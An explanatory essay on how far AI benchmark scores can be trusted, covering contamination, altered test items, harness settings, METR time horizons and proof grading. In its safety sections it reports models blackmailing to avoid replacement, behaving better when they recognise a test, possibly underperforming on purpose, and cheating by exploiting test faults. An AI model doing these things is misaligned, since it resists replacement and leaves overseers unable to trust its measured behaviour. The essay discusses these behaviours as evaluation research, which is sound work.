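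The models with the largest drops could still solve many new problems. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, lost 6 points but got over half of GSM1k right. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such a model can reason, but less well than its GSM8K score suggests.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with variables for names and numbers, then generated 50 versions of each. Changing the numbers generally lowered the scores of the 25 models tested more than changing the names did, and adding clauses relevant to the solution lowered them further. GPT-4o's score barely dropped from the original problems to the new versions.

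Adding irrelevant information to the questions lowered accuracy the most, by up to 65 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as evidence for their hypothesis that the models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning formally. Many readers treated that hypothesis as the paper's finding.

Counterfactual rules test whether a model can follow a stated rule that conflicts with its habits. In 2023 Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues gave models familiar tasks with one assumption changed, such as addition in base 9, where 27 + 62 is 100 instead of 89. GPT-4 did much worse at addition in base 9 than in base 10. Wu and colleagues separately checked whether models had understood the changed rule, since a model that misreads the rule may reason correctly from the wrong starting point.

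The same year, Thomas McCoy and colleagues found that success also depends on how probable the right answer is as text. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51 per cent of the time when the hidden message was a probable sentence, but only 13 per cent when it was an improbable one, even though the decoding procedure was the same. A cipher test made only of ordinary sentences would therefore overstate how well the model follows the procedure, although ordinary sentences may be what a user cares about.

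### How far the gaps have closed

These results describe models from 2024 and earlier, most of which did little reasoning before they answered. Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, have closed some of the gaps.

In *Absurd World*, Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026) gave models commentary on penalty shoot-outs, some with altered rules such as a point for each miss, and asked them to name the winner. Gemma-2-27B, an older model from Google, was right in 81 per cent of games under normal rules and 48 per cent when misses earned a point. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and a version of Nvidia's Nemotron, were right in all 100 games under each of seven sets of rules. Their true error rate could still be up to about 3 per cent under any one set, but they clearly did not share the older model's difficulty with this simple task.

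Both reasoning models did slightly worse with three solved examples in the prompt, and DeepSeek-R1 fell to 88 per cent when misses were scored. For most other models the effect of the examples is unclear, because Albright and colleagues chose this test's questions from the half that models had done worst on. This selection matters less for models that had already answered every question correctly.

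The evidence on changing the numbers in a problem is more disputed. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (Barker, Lakha and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write each solution as a formula, then checks that the formula gives the original answer. In one problem, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, so the total is 48 + 48/2 = 72. A program changes the 48 to 30 and "half" to "a fifth", recalculates the answer as 30 + 30/5 = 36, and edits the text to match.

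On changed GSM8K problems, GPT-OSS-120B got 87.8 per cent right, DeepSeek-R1 70B 80.6 and Gemma 4 31B 74.2. Barker and colleagues report these as drops of 12.2, 19.4 and 25.8 points from 100 per cent. But they had selected the problems that GPT-OSS originally got right, and the other two models had not solved all of those, so 100 per cent is too high a baseline for those two.

Their totals allow a rough correction. Out of 2,000 original problems, GPT-OSS solved 1,885 and Gemma solved 1,627. If Gemma solved all 115 problems that GPT-OSS missed, it solved 1,512 of the 1,885 that GPT-OSS solved, or 80.2 per cent. If it solved none of the 115, the figure is 86.3 per cent. Gemma's drop would then be about 6 to 12 points instead of 25.8, and the same calculation gives DeepSeek a drop of about 1 to 7 points. Both estimates assume that the 732 problems in the final test resemble the 1,885 they came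 from.

GPT-OSS's 12-point drop also needs careful interpretation, because the test started from problems the model had already solved, so its score was almost bound to fall. But with the same selection, the score fell only 1.2 points on one collection of shorter problems and not at all on another, so selection alone probably doesn't explain the larger drop. Some of the changed problems may be faulty, since most of the validation was automatic, and Barker and colleagues say that some apparent failures may come from answers that were cut off or hard to parse.

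The cleanest recent evidence of a remaining gap comes from a reading task. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 questions about each of 100 introductions to Wikipedia articles on famous subjects. They then made ten fictitious versions of each introduction by replacing the people, places, dates and quantities with invented ones. Rules kept the versions coherent. For example, the numbers of injured and dead still had to add up to the total number of casualties.

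When a reasoning question had a new answer, all nine models scored 6.5 to 8.1 points lower on the fictitious documents. When the right answer stayed the same, the change ranged from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 1.5, and only three models had a statistically significant drop. Over all questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 95.7 to 92.3 per cent, which means it made 1.78 times as many errors.

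When the models answered reasoning questions about the fictitious documents incorrectly, they rarely gave the real-world answer from memory. Tighidet and colleagues found that only 1.0 to 3.2 per cent of these wrong answers matched the real-world one. Memory could still have helped the models on the real documents, for example by confirming a date they had worked out.

However, the drop may not be specific to reasoning. Scores also fell by 1.9 to 9.3 points on questions that only required finding a stated fact whose value had changed. Mistakes in the new documents or their answer keys could also lower scores, although people reviewed the templates and replacement rules.

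More reasoning didn't remove the gap. For GPT-OSS-20B, it was 3.1 points at the low reasoning setting and 4.4 at both medium and high. Accuracy matters as well as the gap. Of the two versions of OLMo 3, an open model, the one that reasons step by step had the larger gap but was more accurate on both real and fictitious documents, which makes it the better choice for work on unfamiliar documents.

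The large early gaps on school arithmetic have mostly closed for strong models, except in contested results from problems whose numbers were changed automatically. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar documents is smaller than many of those early gaps, but it appears consistently across models.

### From a lower score to "no real reasoning"

Critics often draw a much stronger conclusion from such gaps. In *Line Goes Up?*, Fodor (2025) argues that language models lack robust competence in many language and reasoning tasks and rely on superficial heuristics instead of learning the structure of problems. For example, he reports that GPT-4 answered 65 per cent of public physics questions correctly but only 26 per cent of newly generated ones. He also cites tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs in which GPT-4 got nearly everything right on some versions and nothing right on others.

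Written out in full, the argument needs at least five premises:

1. The changed questions are as hard as the originals.
2. The drop is too large to be chance.
3. Each changed question has one right answer, which its text determines.
4. The model had enough room to give that answer.
5. People who can reason would not show a similar drop.

Making a new test as difficult as the original is harder than it seems, as the ImageNet case shows. There is good evidence that GSM1k is as difficult as the original because people attempted both sets of problems. The physics questions would need similar evidence before anyone could attribute the whole 39-point fall to memorisation.

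Chance alone can make a model's score vary widely between sets of similar problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave each model 50 sets of 100 problems, changing only the names and numbers between sets. The best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. They found it striking that the scores varied at all. But if a model has an 80 per cent chance of solving each problem, its score on 100 problems has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores will typically differ by about 18 points. A perfect reasoner would show no variation, but an 80 per cent success rate already shows that the model isn't one.

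Chance can also affect many models at once. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original 100 problems was towards the high end of the scores on the new sets. This is weaker evidence of contamination than it appears, because all 25 models were tested on the same original problems. If those happened to be slightly easier than their variants, most models would score higher on them even without contamination.

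Adding a remark meant to be irrelevant can leave a problem without a single right answer. If a problem asks how many pens a school needs, adding that the pens have blue caps doesn't change the answer. Adding that three of the pens have dried out might, because a sensible reader could suppose that the school wants working pens and that the fault was mentioned for a reason. An evaluator can test for this by asking several people to solve the changed problem and discarding it if they disagree.

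The test software limits how long a model's answer can be. Zhang and colleagues had to raise this limit from 256 tokens to 1,000 because some models couldn't finish their working. Most scoring rules count an unfinished answer as wrong, and changes that make a problem longer make unfinished answers more likely.

**Human performance** gets the least attention. Albright and colleagues say people find their altered football easy, which is plausible, but they did not measure it. If a distracting clause lowered human scores by 10 points, a 10-point drop in a model would be poor evidence that it doesn't reason. Fodor replies that people fail for different reasons, such as lapses of attention or limits on working memory, whereas models never learned the structure of the problem. That may be true, but the size of a drop can't establish it. Evidence about the kinds of mistakes models make, such as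 applying an old formula where it no longer fits, would help more.

Even if all five premises hold, they support only the claim that the original score overstated the model's reliability. Before concluding that a model doesn't reason at all, one would want to see its score fall to about what it could get by guessing or from memory. The zero scores on some belief tests come closer to that level than a drop from 95 to 92 does.

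### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models solved small versions, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, though they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm didn't help much. Shojaee and colleagues took the collapse as a sign of basic limits in how these models reason.

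That same month, Alex Lawsen objected that the tests were at fault. In one puzzle, pairs of people must cross a river under restrictions on who may be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution, yet the researchers had marked the models wrong for failing to find one. The third premise fails for these versions of the puzzle, so the scores on them are not evidence about reasoning.

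Lawsen also objected that the longest Hanoi solutions would not fit within the output limit of 64,000 tokens. A puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 10 disks need 1,023 moves and 13 need 8,191. At roughly 10 tokens a move, these solutions take about 10,000 and 82,000 tokens. The objection holds for 13 disks, but models were already failing at 10 or fewer, so the limit can't explain where the collapse began unless a model had used most of its tokens on reasoning.

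Small error rates also compound over a long list of moves. If a model has a 0.999 probability of getting each move right, independently of the others, its probability of getting all 1,023 right is only about 0.36. At 0.99 per move, it is about 1 in 30,000. A score that counts only perfect lists can therefore fall from near 100 per cent to near zero without any sudden change in the model. Many people who understand the puzzle would presumably also make a mistake somewhere in a thousand moves, at least without disks to look at.

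When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the solution, several models produced one for 15 disks. This shows that the models could state the procedure, but the program is a standard exercise found all over the web, and a computer carries out the moves. Whether writing it counts as solving the puzzle depends on the construct. The program is good evidence that a model knows the method, but it doesn't change the original result if the construct is carrying out a long procedure without tools.

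Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran the puzzles in July 2025. When they used only solvable river crossings, models handled cases with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models still failed at around eight disks, even when allowed to work in stages. Part of the reported collapse therefore came from the tests, and part was a real limit on reliable execution. Neither shows that the reasoning on smaller puzzles was an illusion.

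### Contamination, and how to detect it

Researchers usually suspect contamination when a model does better on old questions than on new ones. In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out that, besides copies of the test items, training data may contain paraphrases, fragments of solutions, online discussions of an item, or text generated by another model that had been exposed to it.

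A developer with access to the training data can search it for long sequences of words that also occur in the test. This finds exact copies but misses paraphrases. Outsiders can seldom do this search, so they have to look in the model's behaviour for signs that the test was in the training data.

One sign of memorisation is that a model gives unusually high probability to the text of the test items. Zhang and colleagues found that models which gave GSM8K's test problems higher probabilities also tended to have larger drops in accuracy from GSM8K to GSM1k, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. This suggests that some models had partly memorised the benchmark. It doesn't prove that any particular model did, because a model may also give a problem a high probability after training on thousands of similar ones.

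Contamination also doesn't necessarily raise a score by much. Zhang and colleagues found a gap in every Mistral model they tested except the largest. It seems unlikely that Mistral had kept the benchmark out of the training data for that model alone. The researchers lean towards the view that a strong enough model can solve the new problems whether or not it has seen the old ones.

Song and colleagues propose an audit that needs only the model's answers. In one condition, one copy of a model passes the full question to a second copy, which answers it. In the other, several copies each delete parts of the question, reword it and add noise before passing it on. The damaged versions should not lead to better answers than the full one. If they do, Song and colleagues suspect that the fragments have triggered memories of the benchmark. They report such gains in several models.

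This is weaker evidence than a comparison with new questions. Several rewritten versions give the answering model more text, and one of them may clarify the question or hint at the solution. The audit also used only 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

### SWE-bench and the meaning of a pass

Contamination and faulty marking can also combine. In SWE-bench, models repair real bugs in open-source software, and a repair counts as correct if the code then passes a set of tests. SWE-bench Verified is a selection of 500 of these problems that programmers checked by hand.

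In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because models often failed them. OpenAI found that at least 59.4 per cent of them, about 82 problems or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and said that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

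Together, the two faults make both a pass and a fail ambiguous. Suppose a test requires a function to have a name that isn't in the bug report. A programmer who fixes the bug correctly but picks another name will fail, while a model that has memorized the original fix will pass. A pass on such an item may be better evidence of memory than of skill. If a model's score rises from 80 to 85 per cent, it may have become better at programming or may only have memorized more of the published fixes.

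SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI released in 2025, takes some of its problems from private company code to limit exposure. At its release the best models solved about 23 per cent of the problems, compared with more than 70 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. The new problems are also longer and harder, so the difference does not measure contamination. Tests for private code can still be faulty, and outsiders have a harder time finding the faults.

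## From the test to actual use

After a company picks a model based on its test score, it runs the model in different software, with different tools, for customers who have no answer key. In this new setting, the model may give a different answer even to a question copied word for word from the test. Predictive validity is the degree to which a test score predicts later performance. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, applies the term to agents, systems in which a language model writes text and also takes actions such as running code or sending emails.

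Suppose a help-desk assistant gets 90 per cent of test questions right in the evaluator's software, 82 per cent of the same questions right in the company's software, and 75 per cent of customers' own questions right there. The drop of 15 points has two parts:

setting gap = 82 − 90 = −8

question gap = 75 − 82 = −7

Fresh items and altered versions are meant to reveal the question gap. The setting gap would remain even if customers asked exactly what the test asked. The score can predict the assistant's success rate only if both gaps are small or known in advance. To predict which of two models will do better, the gaps only have to be similar for both. Either way, the test has to record what the model does and not only what it writes about itself. The model must also not behave differently because it recognises a test, and a pass has to be something the user would accept as success.

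### The software around the model

A scaffold, also called a harness, is the software that turns a model into an agent. It supplies instructions, carries out the model's commands and controls how much of its earlier work the model can still see. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs benchmarks independently of developers, reports that switching scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified changed scores by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model.

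An open model's score can also depend on the provider, because many companies host the same model. Epoch ran several open models through different providers on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. On Epoch's chart, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, GLM-4.6 scored around 80 per cent with some providers and below 40 with others. Much of the spread arose because some providers rejected requests, cut answers short or allowed less text than they advertised. In this experiment, Epoch counted requests that kept failing as wrong answers, which it normally avoids. The lowest scores are therefore poor evidence of what GLM-4.6 knows, but customers of those providers would have met the same faults.

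Prompts and sampling settings mattered less. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for GPT-OSS, the model's average score ranged from 74 to 80 per cent, and the differences were not statistically significant. A single run on 198 questions has a standard error of about 3 points at scores in this range. Epoch also found that most developers' published GPQA scores closely match those from its own runs. So the setting gap seems to be small when the questions are short and the provider works properly.

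An agent's score can depend on the computing resources it is given. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran one model in one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of programming tasks, and changed only those resources. The score was 6 points higher with no limits than with strict ones. Raising the limits to three times the recommended level mostly prevented crashes, and any change in the score was within the noise. Beyond that level, the score rose by almost 4 points while the crash rate fell by only 1.6 points, because the agent could use approaches that need a lot of memory. Tight limits favour models that write efficient code, while loose ones favour models that use resource-intensive tools. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of under 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their settings.

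### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The largest recent difference between settings comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to work out without instructions. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

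ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter version. The two published scores also differ in reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
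|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

Scores under the two harnesses differ by 80.5 points at low effort and 35.9 at maximum effort, because going from low to maximum effort adds 45 points under the Standard harness but less than one under the Provider Adapter. No fixed correction can therefore convert a score from one harness into a score from the other.

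OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how such a gap can arise. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again before the next one. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public games.

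OpenAI recommends testing with these settings because its products use them. It has an interest in the higher score, but its reasoning is sound for someone who wants to know how the model will perform in those products. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models through one minimal interface, and thinks a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. The shared interface gives every model the same conditions, but it can still suit one model's training better than another's. ARC Prize now reports both scores with labels.

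It is easy to compare scores from different harnesses by mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent spread widely, including through TNW's own coverage. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 per cent. That was still a very large improvement, but of 55 points instead of 92.

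### What a model says it would do

Safety tests often concern what a model tends to do (its propensities) rather than what it can do (its capabilities). Many resemble questionnaires. In one item from TrustLLM, a trustworthiness benchmark, the model is told that it is a babysitter and given two options: exposing the child to something potentially lethal or keeping the child safe and entertained.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that such answers are a poor guide to what an agent built on the same model will do. The inference needs two assumptions. Answers to short descriptions must carry over to behaviour inside a scaffold, and behaviour in some situations must carry over to others. They concentrate on the scaffold and describe four differences:

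- **Inputs.** A questionnaire states the morally important facts. An agent may have to find them among chat messages, files and emails about lunch.
- **Outputs.** The questionnaire usually offers a few options, while an agent builds its own plan from small actions that can each look harmless.
- **Interaction.** The agent sees the results of its actions and adapts to them over many steps.
- **Internal processing.** A scaffold can add memory and prompt the model to plan, which changes how it arrives at an action.

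These differences make a mismatch likely, but only experiments can show that one exists. The most relevant experiments they cite compare the same model in both roles. Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models which usually refused harmful requests in a chat often carried them out as agents. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found that, after standard preference training, a misaligned model behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks.

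The paper's other evidence is less direct. For instance, scaffolds raise scores on mathematics and programming, but this is a change in capability, which need not alter what a model tends to do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their case preliminary and say the scaffold assumption is an open empirical question.

Questionnaire answers might still rank models correctly. If models that choose more harmful options also do more harm as agents, a questionnaire would be a useful, inexpensive screen even if it got every rate wrong. An evaluator could check this by giving 20 models both a questionnaire and an agent test and correlating the scores. The paper provides strong evidence against reading a refusal rate in chat as a refusal rate for agents, but it doesn't settle whether questionnaires rank models correctly.

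Models often change their answers when the wording changes, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that unreliable answers can't be valid evidence of behaviour. They doubt that an evaluator could solve this by averaging over many wordings, because choosing between actions is a matter of kind and not of degree. That seems too strict, since a model that picks the harmful option in 12 of 100 wordings has a measurable rate. However, the rate would still describe only its answers to questionnaires. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that their objections don't apply to more modest uses, such as testing whether a model can predict people's moral judgements.

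Testing the agent itself is the natural remedy, but it brings back the problem of settings, because a developer's customers can put its model into scaffolds the developer has never seen. Many tests also use another language model to play the agent's customer. Caban cites a study by Seshadri and colleagues in which an agent's success rate on shop-assistant tasks varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the customer. Agents scored lower on hard tasks and higher on moderately difficult ones with simulated customers than with real people.

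### When a model recognises a test

Another weakness of staged scenarios is that a model may recognise them. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to tell the two apart. The chance that Gemini 2.5 Pro rated a random test item as more test-like than a random real one was 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing. Models can therefore often recognise tests when asked, but this result doesn't establish whether they think about it unprompted or act on it.

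Models may behave differently when they recognise a test. In a 2025 experiment, Aengus Lynch and colleagues put models in charge of email at a fictional company, where some resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 did so in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. The researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so something else in a run may have influenced both what the model wrote and what it did. But the gap is large enough that an average over all runs would be an unreliable estimate of the blackmail rate in either group.

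METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and observed substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the test environment, but its summary gives no rate. Capability scores may also be at risk. In a February progress report, METR (2026) warned that capable models may hold back on tests, and described work on automated monitors to catch deliberate underperformance.

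Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, explains what this does to the inference from a score. Let θ and θ′ be two accounts of how a model behaves in every situation, and let P(D | θ) be the probability of a set of test results D if θ is right. If

P(D | θ) = P(D | θ′) for every possible D

then no result of that test can favour either account. For example, θ might be "refuses dangerous requests" and θ′ "refuses dangerous requests when there are signs of a test". A model that fits θ′ need not be scheming. Its safety training may simply have used prompts that look like tests, so that it never learned to refuse elsewhere. By Bayes' rule,

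P(θ | D) / P(θ′ | D) = [P(θ) / P(θ′)] × [P(D | θ) / P(D | θ′)]

and since the last ratio is 1, an evaluator who started out thinking the two accounts equally likely must still think so after a perfect score.

This result depends on the two accounts giving exactly the same test results. If the model recognises tests imperfectly, an evaluator can find the problem but badly underestimate it. Suppose a model recognises 90 per cent of test items and always behaves well on those, but misbehaves on 10 per cent of the rest. It then misbehaves on 1 per cent of test items, and its chance of getting through 300 independent items without a fault is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A test of that length would probably expose the misbehaviour, but the measured rate of 1 per cent would be a tenth of the rate in use, assuming the model never mistakes real use for a test.

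In Santos-Grueiro's account, behavioural tests can still find failures and support claims about conditions like those of the test. Claims about other conditions need further evidence, such as from examining the network's internal workings. Records of real use would also help, though they can only show a problem after deployment has begun.

### Three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR ran into a different difficulty when it tried to measure Sol's time horizon. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, which one can write as

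p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50 per cent time horizon, the length at which the model succeeds half the time.

METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. It detected this more often with Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same type of harness. The horizon then depended on how METR marked those attempts:

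| Mark for detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | none reported |

The range is so wide partly because the horizon lies near or beyond the longest tasks, where there is little data to fit the curve. Suppose β is 0.8. A model that succeeds on 55 per cent of eight-hour tasks then has a horizon of about 10 hours. At 85 per cent the horizon is about 70 hours, and at 95 per cent about 320. These success rates are invented, but they show how a moderate change in marking can multiply the horizon by 30.

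Discarding the attempts in which a model cheats assumes that it would otherwise have succeeded in them as often as in the rest. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task. It succeeds honestly in four, fails honestly in two and cheats in four. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 80 per cent if it counts as success, and 67 per cent if the evaluator discards those attempts. If the forbidden routes had been closed, the true rate could have been anything from 40 to 80 per cent. If the model cheats mainly on tasks it can't otherwise solve, 67 per cent is too high. In Sol's case, discarding also left no data for several informative long tasks.

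METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, but based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

Sol's rank also depends on the marking. Transformer notes that 11.3 hours puts it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, whereas 270 hours would put it far above Opus. The ranking would still depend on the marking rule if the same rule were applied to every model, because some models cheat much more than others. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports rates from 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 per cent for Grok on CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety. Those rates may not apply to METR's tasks,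 since METR thinks prompts and the exact wording of a task can influence how often a model cheats.

### When a pass breaks the rules

Suppose a mathematics exam forbids calculators and a pupil uses one. The right answers are no longer evidence of mental arithmetic, but they may be fair evidence of how the pupil would manage in a shop, where they could use a calculator. Whether an answer reached by a forbidden method should count as wrong depends on whether the evaluator wants to measure performance under that restriction.

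Cheating should normally count as failure when we estimate how long a task someone can hand to Sol. A model can pass a test by exploiting a fault in the environment without producing the software that the task required, and an employer would reject that work. The 270-hour figure therefore does not measure useful work. The 11.3-hour figure is the best of the three for this purpose, although it still counts any cheating that METR failed to detect as success.

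A conclusion about capability is harder to support. A model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so marking the attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability. It is better to block the forbidden route and run the task again. If the conclusion is about whether a model follows instructions, the cheating rate is itself the result, and including it only as part of a time horizon hides it.

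The model must also have been able to know about the restriction. If the designer had a restriction in mind but never stated or implied it, a model that broke it has still solved the task as set, and the item is at fault. Evaluators could report separate counts for attempts that passed within the rules, attempts that passed by breaking them, and attempts that failed. Readers could then decide which attempts to count as successes for their purpose.

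### From timed tasks to work

Even if the marking were settled, an 11-hour horizon would not mean that a model can take over 11 hours of an engineer's job. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work: a program can mark every task, none involves other agents, and few limit resources or punish mistakes. Witkin concludes that the benchmark has almost no bearing on whether models will replace workers. These differences are good reasons to expect models to succeed less often in real jobs, but measuring how much less often would require data from those jobs.

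Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of tasks that models could complete with 80 per cent success in OpenAI's own work grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. This evidence is more relevant to actual use than another benchmark would be, but employees choose which tasks to give a model. If they hand over messier tasks as models improve, the data will understate progress.

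METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these tasks, drawing on a report in MIT Technology Review. In one, models designed new evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

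## Whether the written reasoning is sound

Philosophical arguments have no answer key for their conclusions, so markers have to judge the steps. Some evaluators do the same in mathematics, counting an answer only if the steps given for it are right, even when there is an answer key. Rule 3 turned this standard into a formula, but the formula doesn't specify what makes a step right or who should decide.

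### Three judgements about a solution

A marker has to judge whether each step is true, whether each step follows from what came before, and whether the steps together establish the answer. (Whether they reflect what actually produced the answer is a separate matter, faithfulness.)

Suppose two models are asked for the area of a triangle with a base of 6 cm and a height of 4 cm. The correct answer is half of 6 × 4, or 12 square centimetres. The first model writes that the area is the base times the height, that 6 × 4 = 12, and that the area is therefore 12. It leaves out the half and also multiplies wrongly, and the two errors cancel. The second model writes that the area is half the base times the height, that 6 × 4 = 26, and that the area is therefore 13. Its method is correct, and its only error is in the multiplication.

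An evaluator who looks only at the answer passes the first model and fails the second. Counting true steps doesn't separate them, because each solution has one true statement out of three. If the evaluator instead counts the steps that introduce a new error, the first model has two and the second has one, because the second model's false conclusion follows from the line before. This count is closer to how a teacher would see the two solutions.

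A solution can also fail to prove its answer even when every step is true. Asked for every positive whole number whose square is twice the number, a model might write that 2² = 4 and 2 × 2 = 4, then answer "only 2". The answer is right, but the solution doesn't rule out other numbers.

Whether a step has to be true also depends on its role in the argument. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) gives a short logic proof with a justification for each line. The proof assumes A, then assumes B, restates A, and concludes that B implies A. Neither assumption has to be true, so a marker who failed the proof for assuming something false would be wrong.

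### Outcome marking and step-by-step marking

Outcome marking checks the final answer, while step-by-step marking checks every step. Developers train reward models to do either job. In the notation of *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), an outcome reward model takes a question q and a whole solution x, and estimates the probability that the final answer is right:

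p = ORM(q, x)

A process reward model estimates the probability that step t is correct, given the question and the earlier steps:

pₜ = PRM([q, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁], xₜ)

An evaluator can multiply the step probabilities to get a single score for the solution, but the product tends to be lower for longer solutions, as with string probabilities.

The best-known case for step marking is *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), from OpenAI. In one experiment, the researchers trained reward models on identical sets of solutions with three kinds of label. The first two, for individual steps and for whole solutions, came from a large process reward model. The third recorded only whether the final answer was right. Step labels worked best at every amount of data, and final-answer labels worked worst. Final-answer labels reward false positives, which are solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning.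 The researchers caution that their set of problems may exaggerate this weakness.

The researchers judged each reward model by whether the solutions it ranked highest had the right final answer. Their result therefore shows that step labels help train a reward model that is better at picking solutions with right answers, but not that an evaluation should measure the steps for their own sake.

People can label steps reliably, but at great expense. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes rewarding a model only for predicting whether a solution's outcome is correct, since checking the steps well should help it predict. This works only as far as the steps determine the outcome, which they don't when errors cancel out, as in the triangle problem. Models trained to mark steps have also tended to do poorly on problems harder than the school and competition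 sets they learned from.

### Marking full proofs

A proof problem often has no final answer to check, so the marker has to read the argument. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested 11 reasoning models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a contest of six proof problems for school pupils. They began within hours of the problems' release, which made contamination unlikely for the models tested first.

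Each model attempted every problem four times. Four experts with experience of olympiad mathematics marked the solutions out of 7, with two of them marking each problem independently. They had written a marking scheme for each problem and practised on three problems from the previous year. For most models, they didn't know which one had written the solution they were marking.

The May version of DeepSeek-R1 did best, with an average of 12.6 points out of 42, or 30 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 10.3, o3 got 9.1 and o4-mini got 8.0. The other seven models scored below 5 per cent, and only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks. At the time, leading models matched top human competitors in contests where the answer is only a number.

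This gap doesn't measure the effect of marking the steps, because the USAMO problems are also harder than those in the number-only contests. Zheng and colleagues made a fairer comparison by marking the same problems with and without counting the reasoning. Counting it lowered the best score by less than one point out of 10.

The kinds of error the models made are better evidence that training on final answers had left weaknesses. Models often generalized from a few small cases without proof, which can be enough to find a numerical answer. One model, QwQ, correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfied the condition in Problem 5, then gave only "2" as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues attribute this to the habit of putting one answer in a box, which training rewards. The models also presented almost every problem as solved, whereas people usually know when they haven't solved one.

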